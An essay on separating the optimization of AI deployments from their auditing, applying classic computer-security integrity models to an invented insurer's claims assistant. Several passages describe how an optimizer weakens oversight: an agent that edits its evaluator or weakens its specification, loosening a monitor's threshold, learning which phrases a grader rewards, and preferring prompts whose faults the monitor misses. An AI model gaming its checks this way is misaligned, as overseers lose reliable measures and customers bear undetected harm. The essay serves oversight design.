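# Should the System That Optimizes an AI Deployment Also Audit It?

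## What does it mean for one system to optimize and audit an AI deployment?

An AI deployment is a language model in use, together with its written instructions, the tools it can call, the rules that send requests to one model or another, and the settings for all of these. A company that runs a deployment adjusts it to make the answers better, faster or cheaper, and checks it for errors and for harmful or dishonest behavior. The optimizer is whatever does the adjusting, and the auditor is whatever compares the deployment with a standard and reports the result. Either one can be a program, a model or a team of people.

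Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", usually against a pre-existing standard. Independence is the hard part because cloud vendors now sell optimization and evaluation together. Accountants have long handled comparable situations through separation of duties, a rule that no single party can both make a change and approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to accounting and financial workflow. Applying the rule to AI requires care in deciding what counts as a single party and which duties to separate.

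### What the optimizer changes

Developers usually start by optimizing the prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each user's message, which they can rewrite in minutes. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Among the systems with data on how prompts were written, 79% used prompts that people wrote by hand, often with a model's help, and only 9% used an automatic prompt optimizer. These figures predate the Microsoft and Amazon products described below.

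Developers also choose among models. In the same survey, 59% of the systems used more than one, and one team routed simple subtasks to small models and complex reasoning to large ones. Routing can also set how much a model reasons. *Measure Then Revise* (2026) varies this at each turn and leaves the prompt unchanged, because prompt edits can break tasks that worked before. Fine-tuning, further training that alters the model itself, was less common. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did not use it, and teams complained that each new version of the underlying model required costly retraining.

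Tool permissions and monitor thresholds are settings too, but they restrain the deployment as well as tune it. Some of the interviewed teams gave their systems read-only access, or only the permissions of the employee using them. A monitor checks individual outputs while the system is in use and flags or blocks suspicious ones, and its threshold is the level of suspicion at which it acts. Loosening either setting often makes a system faster and cheaper, but it also removes a safeguard, so an optimizer that adjusts these settings is also adjusting the oversight.

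### How an optimization loop works

An automated loop proposes a change, tests it, scores the result, and keeps or discards the change. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) describes a commercial version. The service runs the customer's assistant on a set of tasks and scores the answers. A model then reviews the failures and writes alternative configurations, which can include new instructions, reusable procedures, clearer tool descriptions or a different model. The service runs each candidate on the same tasks and ranks them, and the developer deploys the winner with one command. Research tools differ mainly in how they generate candidates. *GEPA* (2025), for instance, introduced an optimizer in which a language model reflects on trial runs in plain language and draws general rules from them.

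According to Microsoft's *agent optimizer overview*, the service rescales every score to a range from 0 to 1, reverses those where lower is better, and averages them across all tasks. It then recommends the candidate with the highest average. In the documentation's sample results, the original configuration averages 0.76, and 83% of its individual scores pass their thresholds. The recommended replacement averages 0.80, but only 80% of its scores pass. The documentation describes a gain of that size in the average as worth deploying, but a company that cared most about failures might prefer the original.

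The decision to keep a change can be put in a line of algebra. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, writes S for the current prompt, p for a proposed edit, S ⊕ p for the edited prompt and R for the measured pass rate. An edit that has cleared some preliminary checks stays in place only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

Whoever controls R, through the test cases or the grading, controls what the loop keeps.

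*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports eight rounds of prompt optimization on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In each round, a group of AI agents searched recent conversations for recurring faults and drafted new prompts, which clinical experts reviewed before they reached users. The company then tested up to three candidates on live traffic for about 48 hours. It excluded any that did worse on safety or on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and promoted whichever of the rest most increased the share of users who came back the next day. In the fourth round, the company excluded a candidate that raised the rate of sycophantic messages from 2.72% to 13.78%.

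Compounding the winners' measured gains across rounds gave a 29.4% improvement in next-day return. But picking the best of several noisy measurements overstates the winner's gain, and after correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues put the improvement at 13.2%. A loop's measured progress can therefore exceed its real progress even when nobody cheats and every component works as designed.

### An invented insurer and eight oversight functions

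In this hypothetical example, an insurer's claims assistant holds 100,000 conversations a month with policyholders. The assistant explains what a policy covers, collects photographs and receipts, and passes the claim to a human handler. A prompt optimizer rewrites the assistant's instructions to raise a score that combines customer ratings, cost, and the share of conversations that finish without a phone call to staff. A monitor reads each reply before the customer does and holds back any that seem to misstate the policy. A monthly audit checks a sample of past conversations against the insurer's rules on treating claimants fairly.

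Oversight of a deployment involves at least eight functions, and a different party could perform each of them. The terms "audit" and "monitor" are therefore too broad to show who holds which powers over this assistant.

| Function | What it involves | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Deciding what behavior is acceptable | Writing the rule that the assistant must not discourage a valid claim |
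| Holding test cases and labels | Choosing the tests, recording the right answers, controlling who can see or edit them | Keeping a file of past claims with the correct answer to each |
| Grading | Scoring outputs against the standard | Judging whether a reply misstated the policy |
| Monitoring in use | Flagging or blocking outputs as they occur | Holding back a doubtful reply |
| Setting thresholds | Choosing the score at which a monitor acts or a test counts as a pass | Deciding how doubtful a reply must be before the monitor stops it |
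| Keeping logs | Recording outputs, changes and decisions | Storing conversations and every version of the prompt |
| Approving releases | Deciding whether a changed deployment goes live | Signing off a new prompt |
| Investigating incidents | Finding out what went wrong and why the checks missed it | Tracing a customer's complaint back to an edit |

Thresholds matter a good deal, even though they look like the most clerical item in the table. If the insurer's monitor flags 2% of conversations, staff have 2,000 to read each month. At 0.5%, they have 500. The lower setting cuts the reading by three quarters, but someone has to decide whether the other 1,500 conversations were worth reading.

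Commercial tools already bundle several of these functions. For a customer with no tests of its own, a single command in Microsoft's toolkit generates both the test tasks and the grading criteria from the assistant's existing instructions. The sample output has 15 tasks and six criteria with weights totaling 33, including 10 for policy compliance and 3 for safety boundaries. The customer can substitute its own criteria. If it accepts the generated set, the toolkit drafts the standard, writes the tests and then optimizes against them, and a hazard missing from the original instructions may well be missing from the standard, the tests and the optimization too. On the same platform, Microsoft (2026) also offers monitoring that checks every user prompt and response.

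During the preview of its optimizer, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warned customers that CloudTrail, its service for recording account activity, did not record calls to the optimization features. It told customers whose work required such a record to wait. An auditor at that time would not have found the optimizer's actions in the usual logs.

### Four senses of "the same system"

Someone who objects that "the same system" both optimizes and audits could mean any of four things.

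The optimizer and the auditor may be the same software. AWS's *AgentCore optimization* describes a service that generates new prompts from records of past sessions, splits live traffic between the old and new versions, and scores each session. The customer chooses an evaluator as what AWS's *Recommendations* calls the "reward signal", and the service rewrites the prompt to score better on it. The research tool in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) combines even more tasks by letting a single AI agent edit prompts, launch evaluation runs, read the results and write the log.

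The optimizer and the auditor may run on the same model, whether or not they share software. Microsoft's optimizer has one setting for the model that grades and another for the model that proposes changes. If the customer leaves the second setting blank, the grading model also proposes the changes.

The same team may be responsible for both optimizing and auditing the assistant, so the people who answer for its cost and ratings also decide what the audit examines and what happens to its findings. Or the teams may be separate but belong to the same company, under the same chief executive and budget. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and seldom publish the results.

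In practice, an optimizer and an auditor can be the same system in one of these senses but not in another. The table below shows four ways the hypothetical insurer could arrange its monthly audit. Each column shows whether the optimizer and the auditor share that element.

| Arrangement | Software | Model | Team | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The optimization product also produces the audit, with another vendor's model as grader | same | different | same | same |
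| The optimization team builds a separate audit program on another vendor's model | different | different | same | same |
| The compliance department builds its own audit program on the optimizer's model | different | same | different | same |
| An outside firm uses its own audit program on the optimizer's model | different | same | different | different |

The insurer could truthfully describe any of the four as a separate audit. Real systems are also separate in some ways and not in others. Wahi's loop uses separate components to diagnose failures, draft edits, grade the drafts and apply them. No component can both propose a change and apply it, but all four run on a single family of models. At Slingshot AI, clinical reviewers and safety tests checked the optimizer's output before it reached users, but one company ran the whole process.

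*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) turns distinctions of this kind into a grading scheme. It scores an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and on who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three scores becomes the overall grade. An auditor whom a regulator appoints, but who uses the audited system's own model and relies on that system's reports about itself, gets a 0. Taking the minimum is severe, and one could argue for a gentler rule. The question about evidence is useful under either rule because it applies to all four senses. An outside firm with its own software and model still depends on the insurer's logs, which someone at the insurer may have write access to.

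### Two intuitions

Nobody should mark their own work, because a party that can change both the work and the marking can often get a better mark more easily by changing the marking. *L3M* (2026), which presents software for building self-improving agents, describes an agent that improves its score by changing the evaluator or weakening the statement it has to prove. It concludes that someone other than the optimizer should hold the specification and the evaluation criteria. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, likewise want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage beyond the optimizer's reach. The same problem arises with people, though the tampering is less obvious. Suppose the insurer's optimization team has spent a quarter reducing the cost per conversation. If the audit suggests that part of the saving came from replies that discouraged customers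 from claiming, that team is badly placed to decide whether the finding is serious.

However, whoever tunes a system needs to know how it fails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026) argues that one loop should find failures, fix them and test the fixes, because the most dangerous failures produce no error message, look fine on dashboards, and often come to light weeks later through customer complaints. AWS is selling that loop, but research supports the general point. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which optimizers that received only scores or short summaries stalled near their starting level, while those with access to full records of past runs could identify recurring faults. At the insurer, an audit might find that the assistant misdescribes cover for water damage. If the optimizer receives only the lower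 fairness score, it cannot identify which sentence of the prompt to change, and the fault remains for another month of 100,000 conversations.

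## Which duties do computer-security models keep apart?

Computer security has a precise version of the rule against marking one's own work. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers worked out who should be able to change a record, a program or a permission, and many of their rules apply to AI deployments with little change. The fullest set comes from *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Military research had concentrated on secrecy, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses had a greater need for integrity, meaning that nobody should be able to corrupt the records through fraud or error. *Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, traces the Clark-Wilson model to double-entry bookkeeping, in which different clerks keep two sets of books that have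 to agree, so most frauds need at least two people.

### Clark and Wilson's nine rules

In Clark and Wilson's model, constrained data items are the records that a business depends on, such as account balances. All other data, including whatever a user types, are unconstrained. Only a transformation procedure, a program that someone has checked for the purpose, may change a constrained item. A typical example is a bank transfer, which either debits one account and credits another or does nothing. An integrity verification procedure checks whether the constrained items are valid, for instance by confirming that the books balance, but doesn't change them.

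Five of the rules, labeled C, cover certification, which takes human judgment, and four, labeled E, cover enforcement, which the computer can do by itself.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must establish whether the constrained items are valid at the time of the check |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure must turn valid items into valid items, and a certifier must list the items it may change |
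| C3 | The list of permissions must keep incompatible duties in different hands |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must convert them into a valid constrained item or reject them, whatever they contain |
| E1 | The system must let only certified procedures change constrained items |
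| E2 | The system must keep a list of which user may run which procedure on which items, and refuse everything else |
| E3 | The system must confirm the identity of each user who tries to run a procedure |
| E4 | Only someone entitled to certify a procedure may change the permissions attached to it, and that person may not run it |

The rules support an argument by induction. If the records are valid at the start (which C1 checks), every permitted procedure keeps them valid (C2), and nothing else can change them (E1), then they stay valid however many procedures run.

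Thirty-eight researchers, system designers and security managers met in October 1987 to test the model. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) collected their findings in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. One working group doubted that the model's inductive argument was sound "for any but toy systems", because nobody had shown that a collection of well-behaved procedures behaves well as a whole. After a second workshop, Ruthberg and Polk (1989) wrote in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* that no completely satisfactory integrity model existed yet. By then Clark and Wilson had suggested that "framework" might describe their work better than "model". The nine rules are therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask about a system than as a proof that it is safe.

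### When the books balance and the goods never arrived

The induction covers only what is inside the computer. Clark and Wilson give the example of a company buying goods, which involves authorizing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorizing payment. An employee who controls all four steps can order from a fictitious supplier, record a delivery that never happened and approve the payment. The books balance, and the computer cannot detect that the goods are missing from the warehouse. Clark and Wilson therefore assign each step to a different person, so that the records match what happened unless several people conspire.

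Part of the protection comes from these people seeing different things. The clerk at the loading dock sees boxes, and the clerk who handles invoices sees a supplier's letterhead. If all four employees worked from the same spreadsheet, the company would have only one source of evidence.

An optimized deployment can go wrong in the same way, with its score rising while its behavior does not improve. Suppose the insurer's assistant used to finish 70% of its conversations without a phone call to staff, and after a few rounds of optimization it finishes 80%. With 100,000 conversations a month, another 10,000 now look resolved. Some of those customers got what they needed, but others may have given up on valid claims, and both outcomes have the same entry in the log. An auditor who recalculates the score from the log will confirm the arithmetic but won't be able to tell whether any customers gave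 up.

At the 1987 workshop, a group that included Wilson dealt with this by dividing verification into two parts. Katzke and Ruthberg record the group's example of a storeroom, where one part balances the inventory figures against each other and the other counts the items in the bins. The group also cited accountants' practice of sending confirmation slips to the other party in a transaction. The insurer could similarly phone 200 customers who ended a conversation without filing a claim and ask them why.

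### Who may change the permissions

Rule E4 is the most relevant to optimizers and auditors. It forbids anyone who certifies a procedure from running it. A programmer who could both approve a payment program and use it on live accounts could add a private exception and then exploit it. Under E4, nobody can change what the system can do and then exploit that change without involving a second person.

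E4 also ties the right to change permissions to the right to certify, and the other rules depend on this link. Suppose a reviewer certifies a payment program for two clerks and one set of accounts, but an operations manager can edit the permission list. The manager can add a third clerk or list a different program without touching anything the reviewer examined. The reviewer's certificate would still be accurate, but it would no longer limit who can run which programs on the accounts. Clark and Wilson considered the link between the two rights critical for this reason.

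Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could get at a file, they wrote, one has to check the file's present permissions, whether O'Hara can change them, and, if not, whether O'Hara can change who may change them. An insurer that reports that its optimizer "has no write access to the test set" has covered only the present permissions.

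The workshop's auditing group proposed deleting E4, along with E1 and C3, as special cases of E2. It reasoned that the permission list is itself data, so a procedure on the list can govern changes to it. But E2 only requires the system to enforce the list. A company could satisfy E2 with a list that lets the optimizer edit its own permissions, which C3 and E4 would rule out.

Clark and Wilson's rule requires a log so that someone can reconstruct an operation. The auditing group in Katzke and Ruthberg's report gave the log more importance. It placed the log's integrity "at the very foundation of the Model" and wanted a logging mechanism that nobody could alter or bypass. The log may show how another control failed, and if the log itself fails, investigators may not learn of the other failure at all. The group also noted that recovery, auditing, performance monitoring and billing each call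 for different data. If the insurer's engineers designed a log for cost control, it might be of little use to an auditor because it recorded the price and length of every conversation but not which version of the prompt produced it.

### Older principles behind the rules

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial on protecting information in shared computers concern independence. They credit one of these, separation of privilege, to an observation by the computer scientist Roger Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust will open it. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes. The insurer would use it if a new prompt needed both a request from the optimizer and an approval from someone else.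 Requiring two approvals from the same administrator's account would not satisfy the principle, because anyone who controlled the account could give both.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism advises designers to minimize the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on. A shared mechanism can carry information between users who should stay apart, and it has to satisfy every one of them. Suppose the insurer's optimizer and its monthly audit both use one grading program. The optimization team wants a cheap, fast grader, and the compliance department wants one that catches rare and expensive mistakes. Any flaw in the program misleads both. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend giving each user a separate copy where possible, so that a dissatisfied user can replace it with something better. They also warn against treating any of their principles as an absolute rule.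 They regard a violation as a sign of possible trouble, which designers should investigate and then either fix or show to be unimportant.

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, set a stricter test for the mechanism that does the checking. It introduced the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what each user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

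Anderson's panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system itself would also have been a poor checking mechanism. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which the panel considered far too many to test completely, and attackers had repeatedly broken into it in authorized exercises.

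The requirement that a system always invoke its checks is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the insurer's optimizer saves money by storing answers to common questions and sending them straight to customers. A growing share of replies then bypasses the monitor, even though nobody has changed the monitor or its threshold.

The engineer K. J. Biba approached integrity through levels of trust, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), also written for the Air Force. Biba gives each subject s (an active program or process) and each object o (such as a file) an integrity level, i. In the best-known version of the policy:

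- s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o);
- s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

Anderson and colleagues summarize this as no reading down and no writing up. Reliable information can flow to less reliable places, but not the other way. In their example, an electricity utility's power-dispatch and metering systems send data to the billing system but accept none from it. If the insurer gives its test set a high integrity level and its optimizer a low one, the optimizer cannot alter the tests.

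None of these models helps a company choose a good rule. Biba defined integrity as consistent adherence to a standard, whether or not the standard is good, so a deployment could have perfect integrity in this sense while following a rule that treats claimants badly.

### The insurer under the nine rules

The insurer's constrained items are the live prompt, the test cases with their correct answers, the monitor's threshold, the log and the permission list. The unconstrained items are customers' messages, the assistant's replies and any prompt that the optimizer has drafted but nobody has released. The 1987 auditing group treated new programs in the same way, as unchecked input until a controlled procedure promoted them to live use.

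Under C1, someone must regularly verify the constrained items. The monthly audit does part of this, and comparing the grader's verdicts with those of experienced claims handlers would do another part. The auditing group observed that confidence in a record declines the longer it goes unchecked, and that a system should report an overdue check. If the insurer skips its audit in a busy month, someone outside the optimization team should hear about it.

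C2 calls for a certified release procedure that runs the tests, confirms the approvals and installs the new prompt. C3 calls for someone to check the permission list for parties that hold incompatible duties, such as drafting prompts and editing the tests. C4 requires the log to include rejected drafts and threshold changes as well as released prompts. The preview of AWS's optimizer would have failed C4 unless the customer kept a separate log, because the optimizer's calls did not appear in the usual account records. C5 covers both drafts and transcripts, since both enter the system as unchecked data.

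E1 rules out editing the live prompt by hand, even in an emergency. Under E2, permissions are listed as triples of user, procedure and data. One entry might let the optimizer run the scoring procedure on the test set, and another might let a claims specialist run the editing procedure on it. E3 requires the optimizer to have its own identity. If it runs under an engineer's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a decision.

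Under E4, the compliance department could certify the release and scoring procedures and control the permission list, provided that it did not run those procedures itself. If the department also builds an audit program and runs it every month, E4 bars it from certifying that program, so somebody else, perhaps an outside actuary, should do so.

| Item | What the optimizer may do | Who may change the item | Main rules |
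|---|---|---|---|
| Live prompt | Submit a draft | A release manager, through the certified procedure | C2, C3, C5, E1 |
| Test cases and correct answers | Submit a draft for scoring | Claims specialists | C3, E2 |
| Monitor threshold | Nothing | The head of claims handling | C3, E2 |
| Log | Add entries by running certified procedures | Nobody, once an entry exists | C4 |
| Permission list | Nothing | The compliance department | E4 |

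This arrangement involves at least five parties besides the optimizer, including the actuary, which is a lot for one claims assistant. Current products divide the duties differently. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, can write the tests it optimizes against, so it combines duties that the table assigns separately to the optimizer and the claims specialists.

### Where the models fit AI badly

Clark and Wilson assume that someone can define a valid state. A ledger is valid if debits equal credits, and a programmer can show that a transfer preserves the equality. A prompt has no comparable equation. The insurer can test a new version on a few hundred cases and estimate how often it misleads people, so certification under C2 is only probabilistic, and the inductive argument that the system remains valid weakens with every release. Suppose each weekly release has an independent 1% chance of introducing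 a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. Periodic verification under C1 therefore matters more here than in a bank, because the insurer cannot rely on the releases to preserve what the last check established.

Biba's policy creates a different difficulty, because an auditor that followed it strictly could not read the transcripts it is meant to audit. An auditor should have a high integrity level, but transcripts have a low one because they contain text from strangers and from the system being audited. The policy forbids reading data with a lower integrity level than one's own. This rule is reasonable, since a customer or the assistant could produce text that sways a language model reading it.

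MITRE's report also describes a more permissive version, the low-water mark policy. A subject may read anything, but its level then falls to that of the least reliable thing it has read:

i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

Biba proved that under this policy information never gains integrity as it passes from one object to another, however many programs handle it. For the insurer, an audit finding could never rank higher in integrity than the transcripts behind it, and the auditor could not use the finding to change a high-integrity item such as the monitor's threshold. Biba concedes that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and can recover only by starting again. LOMAC, a Linux extension, applies the policy to programs that receive network traffic. Anderson and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over such a program cannot rewrite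 the password file, but that routine jobs such as logging became tricky and needed specially trusted code.

C5 offers a better way to handle transcripts because it lets a certified procedure take in untrusted data, as long as the procedure either produces a valid result or rejects the input. The insurer's audit program might extract the policy number, the clause that the assistant cited and the sum it mentioned, and compare all three with the policy database. Ordinary code can do this reliably. But much of what the insurer wants to know, such as whether a reply discouraged a valid claim, depends on tone and context. Only a person or a language model can judge that, and nobody can certify that a language model will behave correctly on every possible transcript, as C5 requires.

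A language-model grader also fails the requirement that a checking mechanism be small. The 1972 panel thought 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and a large language model contains billions of numerical parameters that nobody can inspect line by line. Developers can test the grader and hire people to try to fool it, but Anderson was skeptical of the equivalent exercise for operating systems, in which a "tiger team" of experts tried to break in. A team that succeeded had found some of the flaws, but the panel wrote that if the team failed, the security of the system was unknown. Likewise, the security of a grader is still unknown after it has resisted every attempt to fool it.

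The insurer can still keep the most important mechanism, the reference monitor, small by separating it from the grader. A program short enough for people to examine completely can hold the permission list, write the log and block the release of any prompt that lacks the required results. This program can establish that a particular version of the grader scored a particular draft on an unaltered set of cases, but not that the grader was right, so the insurer still needs outside evidence, such as the telephone calls to customers.

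All of these controls depend on the system they run on. In Katzke and Ruthberg's report, the workshop's assurance group warned that strong programs on a weak operating system inherit its weakness. For many companies, the modern equivalent of that operating system is a cloud account. If the engineers who run the insurer's optimizer also administer the account that holds the tests, the log and the permission list, they can change any of them without running a certified procedure. The table above then describes only how people are supposed to behave.

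### Collusion, a device that broke the rules, and what an optimizer can learn

Separation of duties fails when people collude, as Clark and Wilson admit, but it makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee has to find a partner and risk being reported. How much harder depends on who the other people are. The workshop group that included Wilson defined separation as dividing functions so that people's motives conflict and the results are independently confirmed. It ranked two people entering the same data as a weak form, and many people with very different motives and abilities as the strongest. Clark and Wilson had observed that assigning duties at random makes any proposed collusion "only safe by chance", and the group also recommended random assignment, so that nobody knows in advance who else will handle a transaction.

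By this standard, a second engineer on the insurer's optimization team is a weak check on the first, since both want the score to rise. A claims handler whom the insurer picks at random after the optimizer submits its draft would be a better check.

Nash and Poland raised a different objection in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), which describes a successful product that broke Clark and Wilson's rules. The RGL250 was a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk typed in the payment, and one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team then had to approve it before the device produced an authentication code. The device did not check the clerk's identity, which violates E3. It did keep a full record of instructions and approvals, as C4 requires. It also erased its memory if anyone opened the case, so nobody at a branch could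 alter its procedures, as E4 requires. Several thousand units were in use, and banks' internal and external auditors accepted them.

Nash and Poland infer that the device was sound from its wide adoption, which is weaker evidence than a record of losses would be, but their explanation is persuasive. The banks held the officers responsible for the accuracy of what the clerks typed, so the device identified the officers carefully and did not identify the clerks. An insurer could likewise argue that it does not matter who or what drafts a prompt, as long as identifiable people approve it. The comparison is limited because an officer can check a payee and an amount in a few seconds, but nobody can tell from reading a prompt how it will affect 100,000 conversations. If the approver cannot really check the draft, the insurer has more reason to record where it came from.

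The RGL250 also exposes a weakness in E3. In small branches, one person could serve as both manager and approving officer by holding two identities on the device. The manufacturer suggested this arrangement, and apparently some banks relied on outside controls to make it safe. A team can very easily do the same in software by running its optimizer and its auditor under separate accounts, which the permission list will show as two users.

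Nash and Poland also found fixed roles too rigid for ordinary offices. They proposed letting a person act on an item if their role allows it and they have done nothing else to that item. A purchasing officer could help to enter invoices on a busy day, but could not then verify the same invoices. They warned that staff will borrow each other's passwords when the rules stop work, as when only one authorized person is present over lunch. An insurer with two engineers could follow the proposal by having one draft version 14 of the prompt and the other review it, then swapping roles for version 15. This costs much less than the full table and should catch honest mistakes. It does little about a reviewer's motive to be lenient, because each engineer will soon need the other's approval.

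Neither approach limits what an optimizer can learn. The nine rules and Biba's levels control who may change things, but an optimizer can discover a grader's weaknesses without changing it. Biba's policy even permits a low-integrity program to read high-integrity files, so the insurer's optimizer could read the correct answers to every test case. To prevent that, the insurer also needs a secrecy rule, like those in the military models that Clark and Wilson thought insufficient for business.

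The hidden tests are hard to keep secret because the optimizer has to receive scores, and each score reveals a little about them. Designers of military systems had a similar problem when an analyst needed to move part of a top-secret photograph into a less secret report. They usually relied on a specially trusted program, and Anderson and colleagues remark that such programs often had to solve the hardest part of the problem. An optimizer that submits 500 drafts and receives a score for each has complied with all nine of Clark and Wilson's rules, but it may have learned which phrases raise its score.

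## How can optimizing performance weaken oversight?

An optimizer can weaken a grader without altering it, by learning which phrases earn high scores. Optimization can also weaken a check by changing it, for instance by loosening a monitor's threshold, or by leaving it too little money, time or coverage to work. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a program that minimizes cost will do whatever its target rewards, and a conscientious team may weaken a check through a series of sensible savings.

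### Changing the threshold

Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 100,000 monthly conversations are harmful because the assistant misstates a policy or discourages a valid claim. The monitor has a strict setting and a lax one. Staff review every flagged conversation, at $5 each, and recognize harm when they read it.

| | Strict | Lax |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 800 | 300 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 2,970 | 495 |
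| Cost of reviews | $18,850 | $3,975 |
| Share of flags that prove correct | 21% | 38% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 200 | 700 |

An optimizer that controls the threshold and has to cut costs will choose the lax setting, which saves $14,875 a month. Confirmed incidents also fall from 800 to 300, which makes the assistant look safer, and a larger share of flags prove correct, which makes the monitor look more accurate. Only the last row gets worse, and no report will show it because nobody reads the conversations that the monitor passes.

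The lax setting lets through 500 more harmful conversations, but it is still worth choosing if they do less than $29.75 of harm each on average ($14,875 divided by 500). A customer who is told the wrong deadline for sending a receipt and learns the right one the next day probably loses less than that, but one who gives up a valid claim for a flooded kitchen loses thousands. Choosing a setting therefore requires an estimate of harm, which the monitor's flags don't provide.

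The insurer could detect the change by having staff read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations every month. Under the strict setting, 200 of the 96,230 unflagged conversations are harmful, so the sample should contain about 2. Under the lax setting, 700 of 99,205 are harmful, so it should contain about 7. These counts will vary by chance from month to month. If the insurer investigates whenever it finds five or more harmful conversations, it will catch the lax setting in about 83% of months and raise a false alarm under the strict setting in about 6%. The sample costs $5,000, a third of what the lax setting saves, so an optimizer that controls the sample's budget would have a reason to cut the sample too.

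### Goodhart's law and neglected tasks

The number of confirmed incidents was a fair measure of safety until a party that wanted a low number could change the threshold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, gives the usual modern version, that a measure that becomes a target no longer reliably measures what it was designed to. Hochberg adds that the law doesn't let us predict when or how a measure will fail.

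The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom were more specific in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly. In their simplest case, the employee cares about total effort but not about how it is divided. If t₁ and t₂ are the efforts on two tasks, α₁ and α₂ the rewards for a little more of each, and C the personal cost of working, the employee maximizes

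α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

The employee will work on both tasks only if the bonus rate is the same for each. If the employer cannot measure the second task, it cannot pay a bonus for it, and even a small bonus for the first task draws all the effort away from the second. An employer who needs both tasks done may do best to pay a flat salary, even if it can measure the first task perfectly.

The insurer knows its cost per conversation to the cent, but it knows only roughly how many customers its assistant discourages. A team that earns a bonus for cutting costs will therefore tend to neglect those customers. Adding a bonus for fewer confirmed incidents would worsen the problem, because the team would then earn both bonuses by using the lax threshold.

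Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer dividing tasks between two employees should give one the tasks that are hard to measure and the other those that are easy to measure. Strong incentives for the easily measured tasks then don't draw effort away from the rest. This is an argument for separating the auditor from the optimizer even if both are honest. It applies less neatly to software, which doesn't tire, but a program with one computing budget and one score to raise still has to trade one task against another.

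### An optimizer that paid for the harm

An economist could object that the insurer's problem is the lack of a price on harm, which reorganizing who does what wouldn't fix. If each missed conversation causes h dollars of harm, the strict setting costs $18,850 + 200h in total and the lax setting costs $3,975 + 700h. An optimizer that paid for both the reviews and the harm would switch from lax to strict when h rose above $29.75. The insurer and its customers together would want it to switch at the same point, so nobody would have to supervise the choice.

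A separate auditor might make a worse choice. Suppose h is only $10, and the auditor pays nothing for reviews but takes the blame for every miss. The auditor would insist on the strict setting, which costs $14,875 to prevent $5,000 of harm.

The objection is correct when the optimizer pays the full cost of the harm, but optimizers seldom do. If only a fraction b of the harm comes back to the optimizer's budget, it will choose the lax setting whenever bh is below $29.75. With h at $400 and b at 5%, the optimizer bears only $20, so it saves its $14,875 while customers lose another $200,000. There are several reasons to expect a small b. Customers who give up on a valid claim may never find out that it was valid, so they don't complain. Others complain after the team has collected its annual bonus. And a company cannot pay for more harm than its assets will cover, so it has no financial reason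 to prevent further harm beyond that point.

Charging the optimizer for harm also requires someone to measure that harm. If the count comes from a monitor whose threshold the optimizer sets, the optimizer pays for 800 harmful conversations under the strict setting and 300 under the lax one, which gives it another reason to loosen the monitor. Full liability therefore works only if the harm is measured independently, though it may require little else. If someone outside the optimization team estimated the harm from a random sample, and the team actually paid for it, the insurer could let the team set the threshold.

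### Selecting the faults that a monitor misses

Suppose instead that the optimizer cannot change the threshold, and that its score falls with every reply the monitor flags. It tests two drafts of the assistant's prompt. The first produces 1,000 harmful conversations, mostly because the assistant says something plainly false, and the monitor catches 800. The second produces 1,200, mostly because the assistant is vaguely discouraging, and the monitor catches only 240. The optimizer keeps the second draft. The number of harmful conversations that get past the monitor rises from 200 to 960, even though the monitor itself has not changed.

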